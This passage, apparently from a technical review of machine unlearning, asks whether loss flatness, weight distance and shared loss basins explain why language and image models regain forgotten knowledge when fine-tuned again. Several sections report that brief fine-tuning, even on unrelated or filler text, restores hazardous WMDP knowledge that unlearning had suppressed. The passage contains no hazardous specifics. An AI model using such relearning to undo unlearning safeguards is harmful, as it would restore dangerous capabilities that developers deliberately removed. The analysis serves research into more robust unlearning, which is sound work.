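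Fan and colleagues don't report L2 distances, so the models unlearned with SAM may also have moved further from the original. On WMDP, they ran both NPO and gradient difference for 125 steps, but tuned the learning rate between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. They don't give the rate chosen for each variant. The rates could differ by up to a factor of four, and the distances could differ as a result.

Unlearning may also have suppressed knowledge more in some models than in others. All the NPO variants scored close to chance before relearning, and a four-option test can't measure how much further the knowledge was suppressed. One model might give the correct answer slightly less probability than the alternatives and another almost none, yet both would score about 25 per cent. The second would need more steps to recover even if the curvature were the same.

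The plots follow two random directions through weight space, but relearning doesn't move in a random direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues showed in their basin experiments that moving in random directions can be harmless even when moving in the worst direction is harmful. A surface that looks flat in a random plane can still be steep in the direction that restores the forgotten knowledge. The most relevant measurement would be the curvature along the path that relearning takes.

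The results for the smoothing methods also don't fully fit the explanation. The curvature penalty targets curvature most directly, yet SAM resisted relearning better in every setting in the table. Tuning could explain this, and without measured curvatures we can't tell which method produced the flatter loss.

Varying ρ comes closer to a controlled test because the method stays the same. On the Harry Potter books, word-for-word recall after relearning fell as SAM grew stronger, from 70.9 with ρ at 0.001 to 58.4 at 0.01 and 53.0 at 0.1, as the curvature explanation predicts. But the weakest setting did slightly worse than NPO without SAM, and the strongest reduced the model's knowledge of the retain set from 34.7 to 23.9, so general damage may account for part of its lower recall. The score for knowledge of the books' content also rose from 38.3 at the middle setting to 40.5 at the strongest.

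Work on image classifiers gives some reason to doubt that flatness is sufficient. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compares ordinary classifiers of house numbers with classifiers trained by SAM and with "grokked" ones, which kept training long after they had fitted their data, until they generalised much better. After gradient ascent on a forget set of 30 per cent of the training data, accuracy on that set was 12.7 per cent for the ordinary model, 9.1 for the SAM model and 1.7 for the grokked one. The grokked model also kept the highest accuracy on the retain set. The paper concludes that flatness alone doesn't explain the advantage and points to reorganised internal representations. However, the experiment measured how well the models unlearned, not how quickly they relearned, and it used SAM to flatten the original model's loss, not the forget loss during unlearning.

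Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, recommend the opposite treatment of the forget set. For a simple two-layer network, they prove that SAM loses its usual resistance to memorising noise when it is used for unlearning. Their method for image classifiers splits the model into two parts, using SAM for the retain set in one and deliberately increasing sharpness for the forget set in the other. They report their best results with this combination, especially for heavily memorised images. These results show that a sharp forget loss can accompany effective unlearning, but they don't directly contradict Fan and colleagues because they concern forgetting rather than relearning.

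Flatness and distance may also be less separate than the dispute suggests. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes flattening the forget objective as enlarging the margin against relearning, which is in effect a distance. Suppose forgotten knowledge returns once the loss on the forget set has fallen by 1. Relearning then has to move the weights by only 0.1 if the loss falls by 10 per unit of distance, but by 1 if it falls by 1 per unit. The original model could be equally far away in both cases. Flattening changes the distance to the nearest weights that restore the knowledge, which the L2 distance from the original model doesn't measure.

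## Whether a shared basin shows that knowledge has been kept

According to the proximity argument, if no loss barrier separates the original and unlearned models, that is a sign that the knowledge is still in the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers fit this pattern, but it isn't a general rule. A model can lose knowledge without leaving the original's basin, and a barrier can separate two models with exactly the same knowledge. What a shared basin proves depends on which loss defines the basin and on what else could raise the loss between the two models.

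### Two losses on the same line

An original model and its unlearned version can share a basin only in the retain loss, because unlearning is meant to raise the forget loss. The retain loss includes no examples from the forget set, so it can stay low along the line between the two models whether or not the forgotten knowledge survives.

Models in the same loss basin on one dataset can behave very differently on another. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found this in text classifiers built on the language model BERT. The classifiers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and some relied on a shortcut, answering yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words. On ordinary test data, the shortcut models were all in one basin. On a test set designed to expose the shortcut, the loss was much lower partway between the weights of two of these models than at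 either model, although accuracy improved less consistently.

The barrier on the forget set is no better a guide to whether knowledge has been kept, because it can be zero even if the unlearned model has forgotten everything. It is more informative to see where the forget loss rises along the line between the original and unlearned weights.

### From the original model to the unlearned one

When Cheng and Amiri interpolated between original and unlearned models on TOFU and MUSE, they saw almost no forgetting until the weights had moved some way from the original.

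This late onset suggests that relearning may not have to move the weights as far as the L2 distance implies. If a model 70 per cent of the way along the line from the original to the unlearned model still behaves like the original, then some weights that hold the knowledge are no further from the unlearned model than 30 per cent of the line's length. Gradient ascent moved Llama-3.2-1B by an average of 0.88, so the nearest such weights would be at most 0.26 away. They could be nearer still, because relearning doesn't have to follow the line.

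Some of the lateness may come from how TOFU scores forgetting. Its main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's output probabilities with the retrained model's. The p-value depends on D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 400 questions, the size of TOFU's largest forget set, the standard approximation gives these values:

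| Gap D | Forget quality (p-value) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 |

Cheng and Amiri count anything above 0.05 as good unlearning. A model that steadily approached the retrained one would therefore seem to forget nothing along most of the line, and then to forget nearly everything at once.

The MUSE scores don't have this problem, since they measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Cheng and Amiri interpret the earlier loss of word-for-word recall as suppression that comes before deeper forgetting. The order may have a simpler explanation. One wrong word early in a long passage can cause errors in everything after it, while a short answer needs only a few correct words, so recall could fall first even if unlearning weakened both equally.

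### Between two unlearned models

The barriers that Cheng and Amiri report are for a different path, between two unlearned models that started from the same original. On the forget set, such a barrier marks a return of the knowledge. Besides straight lines, they tried curves of the form

w(t) = (1 − t)²·w₁ + 2t(1 − t)·w₁₂ + t²·w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the two models and w₁₂ is a third set of weights, trained to keep the losses acceptable along the curve. A smooth curve is therefore easier to find than a smooth line.

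The table gives their barriers by model size and the share of data to be forgotten. Each cell shows the largest rise above the worse endpoint, averaged over the forget-set scores, followed by the mean rise along the path.

| Forget set | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 / 4.1 | 9.6 / 3.0 | 7.5 / 2.8 |
| 5% | 8.2 / 0.9 | 5.9 / 0.8 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
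| 10% | 2.9 / 0.3 | 1.7 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Cheng and Amiri found that the barriers shrink as the model or the forget set grows, but that the smoother paths came with worse unlearning. Two models that have forgotten little are easy to connect because both still behave much like the original. A barrier of zero can therefore be a sign of failed unlearning, and smaller barriers don't necessarily show that larger models settle into one broad region of successful forgetting.

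Even the high barriers don't necessarily separate different basins. If two unlearned models lie at the same distance from the original in perpendicular directions, the model halfway between them is only 71 per cent as far from the original. Since forgetting appears late on the path from the original to an unlearned model, the halfway model may be close enough to the original for some of the knowledge to return. Cheng and Amiri don't report the angles between the displacements, so this remains a possibility.

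Cheng and Amiri also compared models that had unlearned with the same loss but different training procedures. The largest rise averaged 3.0 when only the random seed differed, 8.8 when only one model had seen its examples in order of difficulty, and 8.1 when only one had used an optimiser that takes account of curvature. They conclude that such pairs probably lie in separate basins. But their table includes a rise of 18.1 for the smallest model and forget set, so it is unclear how large a rise marks a boundary between basins.

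Models joined by a smooth path can also differ widely in privacy. PrivLeak, the MUSE score for signs that a text was in the training data, is ideally zero. Along one smooth curve between two models that had unlearned news articles with RMU, recall, knowledge and utility hardly changed, but PrivLeak ranged from +100 to −100. A model somewhere on that curve should have a nearly ideal PrivLeak score, while its other three scores would be about the same as its neighbours'. In a classifier of biomedical text, accuracy on the forget set was stable along the curve, but accuracy on the retain set varied substantially. Stability in one score along a path is therefore weak evidence about any other score.

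Pal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on relearning. They had Zephyr-7B unlearn WMDP material using either the full forget set or a random 1, 5 or 10 per cent of it, then interpolated between the resulting models. Accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed roughly constant along the line, and almost perfectly constant for the 5 and 10 per cent subsets. They concluded that the models share a basin. But when they took models that had unlearned biology through NPO and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, the models differed clearly in how fast and how far they relearned, and using a small subset seemed to make unlearning less robust.

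These models shared a basin but relearned at different speeds. But the difference appeared only for some combinations of datasets, and four-option accuracy is too coarse to show whether models along the line had suppressed the knowledge equally.

### Between the retrained model and an unlearned one

If unlearning worked by reproducing what retraining does, forgetting scores should also change smoothly along the line between an unlearned model and the retrained one. Cheng and Amiri found that they did not for every method tested except NPO, even when the two models had comparable utility. They conclude that the other methods work through different mechanisms from retraining, drawing on an earlier finding by Lubana and colleagues that linearly connected models tend to rely on similar features.

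In Chen and colleagues' ten-epoch relearning test, the NPO model recovered far more than the retrained model. This suggests that a smooth line to the retrained model does not show that the knowledge is gone. If it did, NPO models should relearn about as slowly as the retrained model. The two groups trained their models separately, so the comparison is not exact.

Unlike the forgetting scores, utility stayed fairly stable between the retrained model and most unlearned ones, except with gradient ascent. This isn't surprising, because retraining on TOFU starts from the same pretrained language model and repeats only the fine-tuning on invented authors. For the image classifiers, retraining went back to the starting weights of the original training run, and accuracy collapsed on the line between the retrained and original models.

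Neither kind of retrained model was trained on its forget set. The two kinds differ in how much training they shared with the original, and this is a more likely reason for the collapse than the missing knowledge. Cheng and Amiri did not also interpolate between the retrained and original language models, which would have made the comparison cleaner. Still, their result suggests that a model never trained on the forget set can share a retain-loss basin with models derived from the original.

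### Barriers from training noise

Frankle and colleagues' experiments showed that image classifiers trained on identical data can have the same kind of barrier between them as the original and retrained classifiers do. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same images from different random starting weights. For ResNet-18, the network in Siddiqui and colleagues' main experiments, the barrier was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100. Random guessing among ten and a hundred classes gives the same error rates, so the barriers were about as high as possible.

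The height of the barrier also depends on the type of network. On handwritten digits, Entezari and colleagues measured a barrier of 0.02 for a network with a single hidden layer and 0.89 for ResNet-18. Both misclassified fewer than 2 per cent of test digits, so the difference can't be due to how well they had learned the task. Entezari and colleagues attribute high barriers mainly to depth.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then finished training both copies on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks, even though both had seen exactly the same data, including any examples that someone might later want to remove.

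For ResNet-18, training noise alone raises the barrier to its maximum, so forgetting can't raise it further. Even a comparison with a second model trained on the full dataset therefore couldn't isolate the effect of forgetting.

This objection is weaker for barriers that appear during unlearning. The sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues measured fades rapidly during training, and unlearning starts from a finished model. Ordinary noise is therefore unlikely to explain the barriers that Siddiqui and colleagues found after some unlearning methods.

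Pretrained networks are also far more stable than randomly initialised ones, by orders of magnitude in Kwok and colleagues' experiments. But the stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, for example, large barriers separated BERT classifiers that relied on shared words from those that were sensitive to sentence structure, even though all of them started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same data. Only the random seed differed, which set the data order and the starting weights of the final layer. The barriers reflected a real difference in how the models generalised, not in which examples they had seen.

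### Reordering hidden units

A barrier can also appear without any training at all, if someone reorders a network's hidden units as Wang did. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the rule for a simple network. Let Wₖ and bₖ be the weights and biases that produce one hidden layer, Wₖ₊₁ the weights that read from it, and P a matrix that reorders its units. The network computes the same function after the replacement

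Wₖ → P·Wₖ, bₖ → P·bₖ, Wₖ₊₁ → Wₖ₊₁·Pᵀ.

They count about 10^55,109 such reorderings for ResNet-50, an image classifier.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the consequences. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and take the function

f(x) = relu(2·x₁) − relu(x₂).

| Network | Unit A: input weights | Unit A: output weight | Unit B: input weights | Unit B: output weight |
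|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| Units swapped | 0, 1 | −1 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| Halfway | 1, 0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0 |

Ignoring signs, the six weights change by 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2. The squares add up to 18, so the L2 distance is √18, or about 4.24, which is more than the original weight vector's length of about 2.65. Yet the original and swapped networks give the same output for every input. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, for example, both give 5. The halfway network gives zero for every input because its output weights are both zero.

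Relearning doesn't reveal the swap either. Reordering the units leaves the loss unchanged and reorders the gradient in the same way as the weights. Each step of gradient descent on the swapped network is therefore a swapped copy of the step on the original. This also holds for Adam, because it applies the same rule to every weight separately. With the same data in the same order, the two networks have identical recovery curves. Entezari and colleagues use this property when they point out that reordering a network before training is equivalent to reordering it afterwards.

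Reordering a poorly unlearned model would therefore make it look better by both distance and barrier without slowing its relearning at all.

Larger networks fail in a similar way when their weights are averaged. *REPAIR* (2022) reports that the activations of hidden units in averaged networks vary less across inputs in deeper layers, until they are nearly constant. The loss on the line can therefore rise even if both endpoints have learned the same things, because averaging mixes units that do different jobs. Interpolating the statistics of normalisation layers, as Siddiqui and colleagues did, wouldn't restore this variation.

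Differences in the order of units may account for much of the barrier between separately trained image classifiers. Across more than 3,000 networks, Entezari and colleagues found that barriers between independent training runs were very similar to barriers between copies of a single network whose units had been randomly reordered. They conjectured that most networks found by ordinary training would share a basin if their units were in matching order, but their search for the right order made little progress in deep networks.

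Ainsworth and colleagues later had more success. One of their methods looks for the order that makes the two weight vectors as close as possible, which takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. They report the first pair of independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier after matching. Some barrier remained on ImageNet, and they also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect. If the conjecture holds for the original and retrained classifiers, they would share a basin after matching, although only the original memorised the forget set.

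### Whether unlearning could reorder the units

Unlearning starts from the original weights and changes them in small steps, so it should leave the units in the same order, with unit 1 of the unlearned model still recognisably unit 1 of the original. If so, the distance between an original model and its unlearned version may be informative, even though distance has no fixed meaning for arbitrary pairs of networks.

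A rough calculation supports this for language models. A feed-forward unit in Llama-3.2-1B has 6,144 incoming and outgoing weights. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, the unit's weight vector has a length of about 1.6, and swapping two unrelated units moves the model about 3.1 in weight space. Gradient difference, NPO, RMU and gradient ascent moved the whole model by less than 1 on average. That is too little to swap even one typical pair of units, although swapping two very small or very similar units would take less movement.

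Image classifiers also seem to keep their units in place during ordinary training. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found the order of units that best matched two separately trained networks at the end of training. The same order matched them at earlier points, where it cut the error barrier from about 70 per cent to between 3 and 8 per cent. It also matched other copies that had split from either network after about five epochs. A single order wouldn't work so widely if units often changed places during training.

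A shared basin also indicates some common structure. *Model Merging* (2026), a text on combining trained models, describes Frankle and colleagues' finding that linearly connected networks share a "winning ticket", a small part of the network that can be trained alone, from its original starting weights, to the accuracy of the whole network. But that accuracy is measured on the whole task, and removing 1 per cent of the training images would hardly affect it, so the common structure may contain nothing specific to the forget set.

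The reply makes reordering an unlikely explanation for the distances in these experiments, but it does not show that greater distance means less surviving knowledge. Chen and colleagues' random noise moved a model much further than RMU did, without reordering any units, and hardly reduced the model's hazardous knowledge.

A loss barrier between the original and unlearned models does not prove that the knowledge was deleted, even when unlearning started from the original weights. Siddiqui and colleagues' connectivity-based fine-tuning started there and produced a large barrier, yet knowledge of the forgotten images came back.

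## Why training on unrelated data can restore what was forgotten

A model can regain forgotten knowledge by training on data that contain none of it. Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers did so when trained on the retain set alone, and several groups have reported similar recoveries in language models. This may happen because the training data and the forgotten data depend on some of the same weights, so a step that improves the model on one can improve it on the other. A short distance in weight space and a shared loss basin explain the recovery less directly, since neither accounts for why training on unrelated data should move the weights towards the forgotten knowledge in particular.

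### When a step on other data lowers the forget loss

Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on the relearning data and g_F the gradient of the forget loss, both at the unlearned weights w. One step of gradient descent with step size s moves the weights to w − s·g_D. If the step is small, the forget loss becomes approximately

L_F(w − s·g_D) ≈ L_F(w) − s·(g_F · g_D).

The forget loss falls when the dot product of the two gradients is positive, meaning they point partly the same way. If they are perpendicular, a small step leaves the forget loss almost unchanged. If they point in opposing directions, training on the other data increases the forgetting.

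In a space with a billion dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.00003. Recovery therefore requires the gradients to have something in common. A single linear layer shows what that could be. Let x be the layer's input for one example and δ the gradient of the loss at its output. For one forget example and one relearning example, the dot product of the weight gradients is

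g_F · g_D = (x_F · x_D) × (δ_F · δ_D).

The first factor is large when the two texts activate the same inputs, as texts with similar wording or subjects often do. The second is large when the two texts require similar corrections. Unlearning can cause this by damaging something the model needs for both, such as the ability to phrase an answer. Correcting the damage on one text then also helps with the other.

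### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1 before unlearning. Its output on the retain data is w₁ + w₂, which should be 2, and its output on the forget data is w₁, which was originally 1. Relearning minimises ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts until they add up to 2.

| Unlearned weights | Distance from the original | Retain output | Weights after relearning | Forget error before | Forget error after |
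|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1) | 0.40 | 1.6 | (0.8, 1.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.6, 1.4) | 0.57 | 2.0 | (0.6, 1.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.80 | 1.2 | (0.6, 1.4) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 1.8) | 0.89 | 2.4 | (0.4, 1.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Unlearning to (0.6, 1) lowers both the retain output and the forget output. Relearning then raises both weights by 0.2 to correct the retain output, which also repairs half the forget error. Unlearning to (0.6, 1.4) raises w₂ to compensate for the fall in w₁, so the retain output stays correct and relearning restores nothing. At (0.6, 1.8), the increase in w₂ makes the retain output too high, so relearning lowers both weights and makes the forgetting worse.

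Unlearning to (0.2, 1) moves the weights twice as far as unlearning to (0.6, 1), yet relearning still repairs half the error. To see why, write Δ for the change that unlearning made, and describe the retain and forget outputs by the vectors r = (1, 1) and f = (1, 0). Then

share of the forget error repaired = [(r · Δ) / (f · Δ)] × [(r · f) / (r · r)].

The first factor measures how much unlearning disturbed the retain output relative to the forget output. The second measures how much a correction to the retain output moves the forget output. Multiplying Δ by any constant leaves the share unchanged.

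The speed of repair doesn't depend on distance either. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining retain error, so 90 per cent of the eventual recovery takes 11 steps from both (0.6, 1) and (0.2, 1). Distance does matter if a test counts knowledge as recovered only once the error falls below a fixed level. With a threshold of 0.3, the nearer model passes after four steps, while the farther one never does because its error stops falling at 0.4.

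The relearning data also affect whether there is anything to refit. Suppose they include a second output, w₂, which should be 1. Only the weights (1, 1) fit both outputs, so full relearning would restore the forgotten output from any of the unlearned models, including (0.6, 1.4). A model can therefore show no damage on the retain data used during unlearning and still recover the forgotten output when it trains on other data.

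The example is linear and covers only the repair of outputs that unlearning disturbed. A language model's loss on text is never zero, so fine-tuning on a new text moves the weights even if unlearning did not change the model's predictions on that text. Still, the example agrees with Sondej and Yang's finding that relearning mostly reversed the forgetting that had disturbed retained knowledge.

### Relearning on part of the forget set

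The data closest to the forgotten content are other parts of the forget set. In an early test on language models, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested the models on others that could not be guessed from the fine-tuning data. The models regained 88 per cent of their pre-unlearning accuracy.

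In a similar test on TOFU, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten invented authors. They fine-tuned it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author, then asked it to name the others. After 30 steps of unlearning and 30 of relearning, the model named another book for 40 per cent of the authors. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the authors named none after the same fine-tuning, so the titles must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

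With further relearning, the success rate fell to 30 per cent after 48 steps and 20 per cent after 60, as the model began to produce titles that resembled the book in its fine-tuning data. The test covered ten authors, so each drop represents one author.

The success rate was above 70 per cent after brief unlearning and fell as unlearning ran longer. The proximity argument predicts this fall, but the two-weight example also produces it, even though the share of error repaired stays the same. A model either produces the right title or doesn't, and the larger error that remains after longer unlearning can be enough to make it fail.

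*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared relearning on equal amounts of data, each the size of the forget set, from three sources: the forget set itself, retain data from the same domains, and general text from outside them. The forget set restored knowledge fastest and with the fewest samples. The other two sources also restored it, but more slowly.

In their main results, Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, started with 78.9 per cent accuracy on a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent, with a term to preserve the original predictions on retain data, cut this to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the learning rate. One pass of training on the forget set then recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising it to about 77 per cent.

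Training on the forget data restores more than training on other data partly because it teaches the knowledge anew, as it would to a model that never had it. O'Brien and colleagues built such models for *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. These models substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of such text (a token is a word or part of a word). Unlearned models, by contrast, have regained much of their score on WMDP biology questions after training on a few samples. Differences in models and training settings make an exact ratio meaningless, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless the unlearned models had kept most of what they needed to answer the questions.

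### Related text that leaves out the answers

Public text on the same subject is less closely related to the forgotten content. Hu and colleagues tested whether such text could restore WMDP material that Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B had unlearned. They picked 15 questions, had GPT-4 write general background on the terms in them, and filtered out any passages that contained answers. They trained the models on this text for one or two passes, then had GPT-4 grade the models' written answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

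For versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned through LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, the average grades were:

| Unlearning method | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The grades probably overstate how much hazardous knowledge returned. Some unlearned models had lost the ability to write and produced strings of repeated fragments. Compared with that, a fluent answer will look like a large improvement to a grader even if it has little substance. One relearned model answered a question about smart-home security with a general essay and received a 6, one point below the original model. The comparison also lacked a control model that never had the knowledge.

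How much knowledge an RMU model appears to recover through relearning depends on the test. Its accuracy on the four-option questions rose from 30.9 to 48.1 per cent, close to the original 51.8. Its written answers barely improved. Their average grade rose from 1.89 to 2.24, and most were still a single token repeated.

The evidence on memorised passages has a better control, a model that had never memorised them. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat to memorise eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel, made it unlearn them, and then trained it on GPT-4's general description of the main characters. Its completions moved back towards the original text, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. Training the control model on the same description did not raise its word-overlap score, which went from 0.145 to 0.141.

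### A controlled test with pairs of names

Hu and colleagues also used a synthetic task to measure how strongly two pieces of knowledge must be linked for one to bring back the other. They trained Llama-2-7b to memorise long lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the lists cut off at "Anthony", so the relearning data never contained the pair. Finally, they gave the model 100 new lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often it produced the pair.

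| Appearances of the pair | 7 relearning steps | 12 steps | 17 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 23% |
| 5 | 2% | 17% | 97% |
| 7 | 8% | 48% | 100% |

During relearning, the loss on "Mark" fell together with the loss on "Anthony", although no training step targeted "Mark". Repetition in the original data made recovery faster and more complete. A model that had never learned the lists didn't produce the pair after the same training. These results are some of the clearest evidence for the gradient mechanism, but the task is artificial, and most facts are not linked by seven identical repetitions.

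Changing the relearning text also had a large effect. Lists of English names ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every case, and lists of women's names restored it in 20 per cent of cases. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it in only 9 per cent, no more than gibberish did, so the shared word was not enough when the surrounding text was different.

A version of this comparison on WMDP used models unlearned with gradient ascent and scored them on the four-option questions:

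| Relearning text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Relevant background in German | 43.8% |
| Relevant background in English | 47.8% |

German background text worked almost as well as English, so most of the recovery must have come from the subject matter rather than the English wording. Technical terms are often similar in the two languages, but the grammar and most other words differ.

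### Whether topic or form matters more

In 2025, members of the same group published BLUR, a benchmark that sorts relearning data into three levels of relevance. For Harry Potter questions, the most relevant texts describe the characters, the middle level covers wizards and magic in general, and the lowest is "Lorem ipsum", a pseudo-Latin filler text. In the BLUR experiments, more relevant text restored more knowledge.

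Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, traced part of that result to the number of training steps. BLUR trained for one pass over each dataset, so the model trained for more steps on the larger datasets. Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same number of steps for every dataset within a benchmark, and reported the best score at any step. They used 9 steps for WMDP, 30 for the Harry Potter questions and 4 for RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about real people. The advantage of the most relevant text over the middle level largely disappeared, and on the Harry Potter questions even the filler did about as well.

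Equal budgets make the comparison fairer, but scores fluctuate during relearning, so the reported score, the highest of 30 measurements, will be partly luck. The score measures word overlap with the original model's answer, and this overlap can rise just because a damaged model starts to write normally again. The test on filler is therefore better evidence that the model resumed answering than that it recovered particular facts.

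Yoon and colleagues propose that the relevant similarity is in form. They measure it by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another, dividing by the length of the longer string, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, turning "born" into "burnt" takes two edits and the longer word has five letters, so their similarity is 0.6.

Their main experiment on TOFU separates a question's form from its topic more cleanly than BLUR does. They had Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn ten invented authors and tested it on questions that asked for an author's full name. One relearning set contained all the other questions about those authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

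Questions in the same form restored more names than questions about the right authors did after gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, they restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the right authors restored none, even though those questions contained the names the model had to produce. Training the model to answer that kind of question evidently mattered more than showing it the names.

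The researchers also measured the gradients at the unlearned weights. The average gradient for the test questions was much closer in direction to the one for the same-form questions than to the one for the same-author questions. The activations at the end of each text were also closer for the same-form questions. This pattern, which the first-order formula requires, appeared with all three unlearning methods.

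TOFU's answers repeat phrases such as "The full name of the author is" before giving the name, and a comparison of losses suggests that these phrases account for what the gradients had in common. During unlearning, the loss on the phrases rose faster than the loss on the names. Relearning on other authors restored the phrases, and the names reappeared with them. Unlearning may therefore have weakened the model's ability to produce the phrases that lead to the names more than its memory of the names.

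However, the questions about other authors came from the retain set, so the experiment also shows what happens when relearning repairs damage to retained knowledge. The damage was severe, as the model's answers on the retain set had a word-overlap score of only 0.10 in a utility test after unlearning, where 1 is a perfect match. This corresponds to the point (0.6, 1) in the two-weight example, and the model had much retained knowledge to refit.

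Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the forget-set questions in varied ways before unlearning, and names no longer returned after 50 unlearning steps. They conclude that variety forces the method to suppress the names directly. But rephrasing also left the model performing much better on the retain set, with a word-overlap score of 0.41, so relearning had less damage to repair. Either effect could explain the better resistance, and the experiment can't separate them.

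The disagreement over whether shared topic or shared form restores forgotten knowledge comes mostly from differences between datasets. TOFU's questions and answers follow rigid templates, so shared form has a strong effect. WMDP's forget set consists of scientific papers and code, and the German text shows that a shared subject can be enough there. The measure of form is also too crude to explain the BLUR results. It gives the pseudo-Latin filler text a similarity of 0.182 to the Harry Potter questions, between text about wizards (0.177) and text about the characters (0.189), which suggests that the score mostly reflects how often letters coincide.

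### Retain images and held-out images

In an appendix, Siddiqui and colleagues compared relearning on the usual retain set with relearning on held-out images that the classifier had not trained on. Neither set contained forgotten images. The held-out images restored less of the forgotten material.

If recovery only required practice at recognising the same ten classes, the two sets should have worked about equally well. The gradient mechanism may explain the difference. The original model was fitted to the retain images, so training on them again tends to move the weights back towards their original values. Held-out images don't have this specific effect because the original model was never trained on them.

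The two-weight example can illustrate this. Suppose the output for a held-out image is also w₁ + w₂, but the correct value is 1.8, so the original model misses it by 0.2. Starting from (0.6, 1), relearning on this image stops at (0.7, 1.1) and repairs only a quarter of the forget error, compared with half for the retain data. The numbers are invented, and the classifiers may differ for other reasons, but the result still counts against the idea that any data of the right kind is enough.

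Xu and colleagues found a related effect in language models that received between 6 and 100 unlearning requests in a row. With moderate settings, gradient ascent and random labels made accuracy collapse on both the forget set and the retain set. Relearning then restored both, so much of the underlying knowledge had survived the collapse. With harsher settings, relearning restored neither. The linear example, in which some repair is always possible once the retain output is wrong, therefore does not hold when the damage is large enough.

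### Text with no evident connection

The strongest claims concern training on text unrelated to the forgotten material. Łucki and colleagues made one of the first such claims in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They reported that fine-tuning on ten unrelated samples restored most of the hazardous knowledge that RMU had suppressed. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues report the opposite for a similar method in *Beyond forgetting* (2026), using up to a hundred times as many samples.

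The studies have used very different texts as their unrelated or least relevant data:

| Study | Relearning text | Amount | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Wikipedia articles | 10 samples | Most of the WMDP knowledge |
| Pal and colleagues | School mathematics or news | Up to 600 samples | Some of the WMDP knowledge |
| Xu and colleagues | General text from other domains | As much as the forget set | Slower than with forget data |
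| Yoon and colleagues | Lorem ipsum | Up to 30 steps | About as much as Harry Potter text |
| Hu and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 epoch | Almost none on WMDP |
| Dang and colleagues | Wikipedia articles | 5 to 1,000 samples | None on WMDP |

The two results on meaningless text need not conflict, because they came from different models and different tests. Lorem ipsum raised a word-overlap score on Harry Potter questions, while gibberish did not raise accuracy on four-option questions about weapons and hacking. A model that had only regained the ability to write would improve on the first test but could still score at chance on the second.

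A text can be unrelated in topic to the forgotten knowledge and still belong to the material that unlearning targeted. Yoon and colleagues recount that Deeb and Roger restored knowledge of business by fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry. The facts used for fine-tuning were also among those that unlearning was meant to remove, and the same unlearning run had suppressed knowledge of both subjects.

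Dang and colleagues used their method, which adds a fixed vector to the activations for forget text, to unlearn biology and cybersecurity together in Zephyr-7B. When the vector was random, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.9 to 26.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on five samples from the biology forget set, which took 15 steps, raised it to 59.0 per cent. Five samples from the cybersecurity forget set raised it to 58.1 per cent, although they contained no biology.

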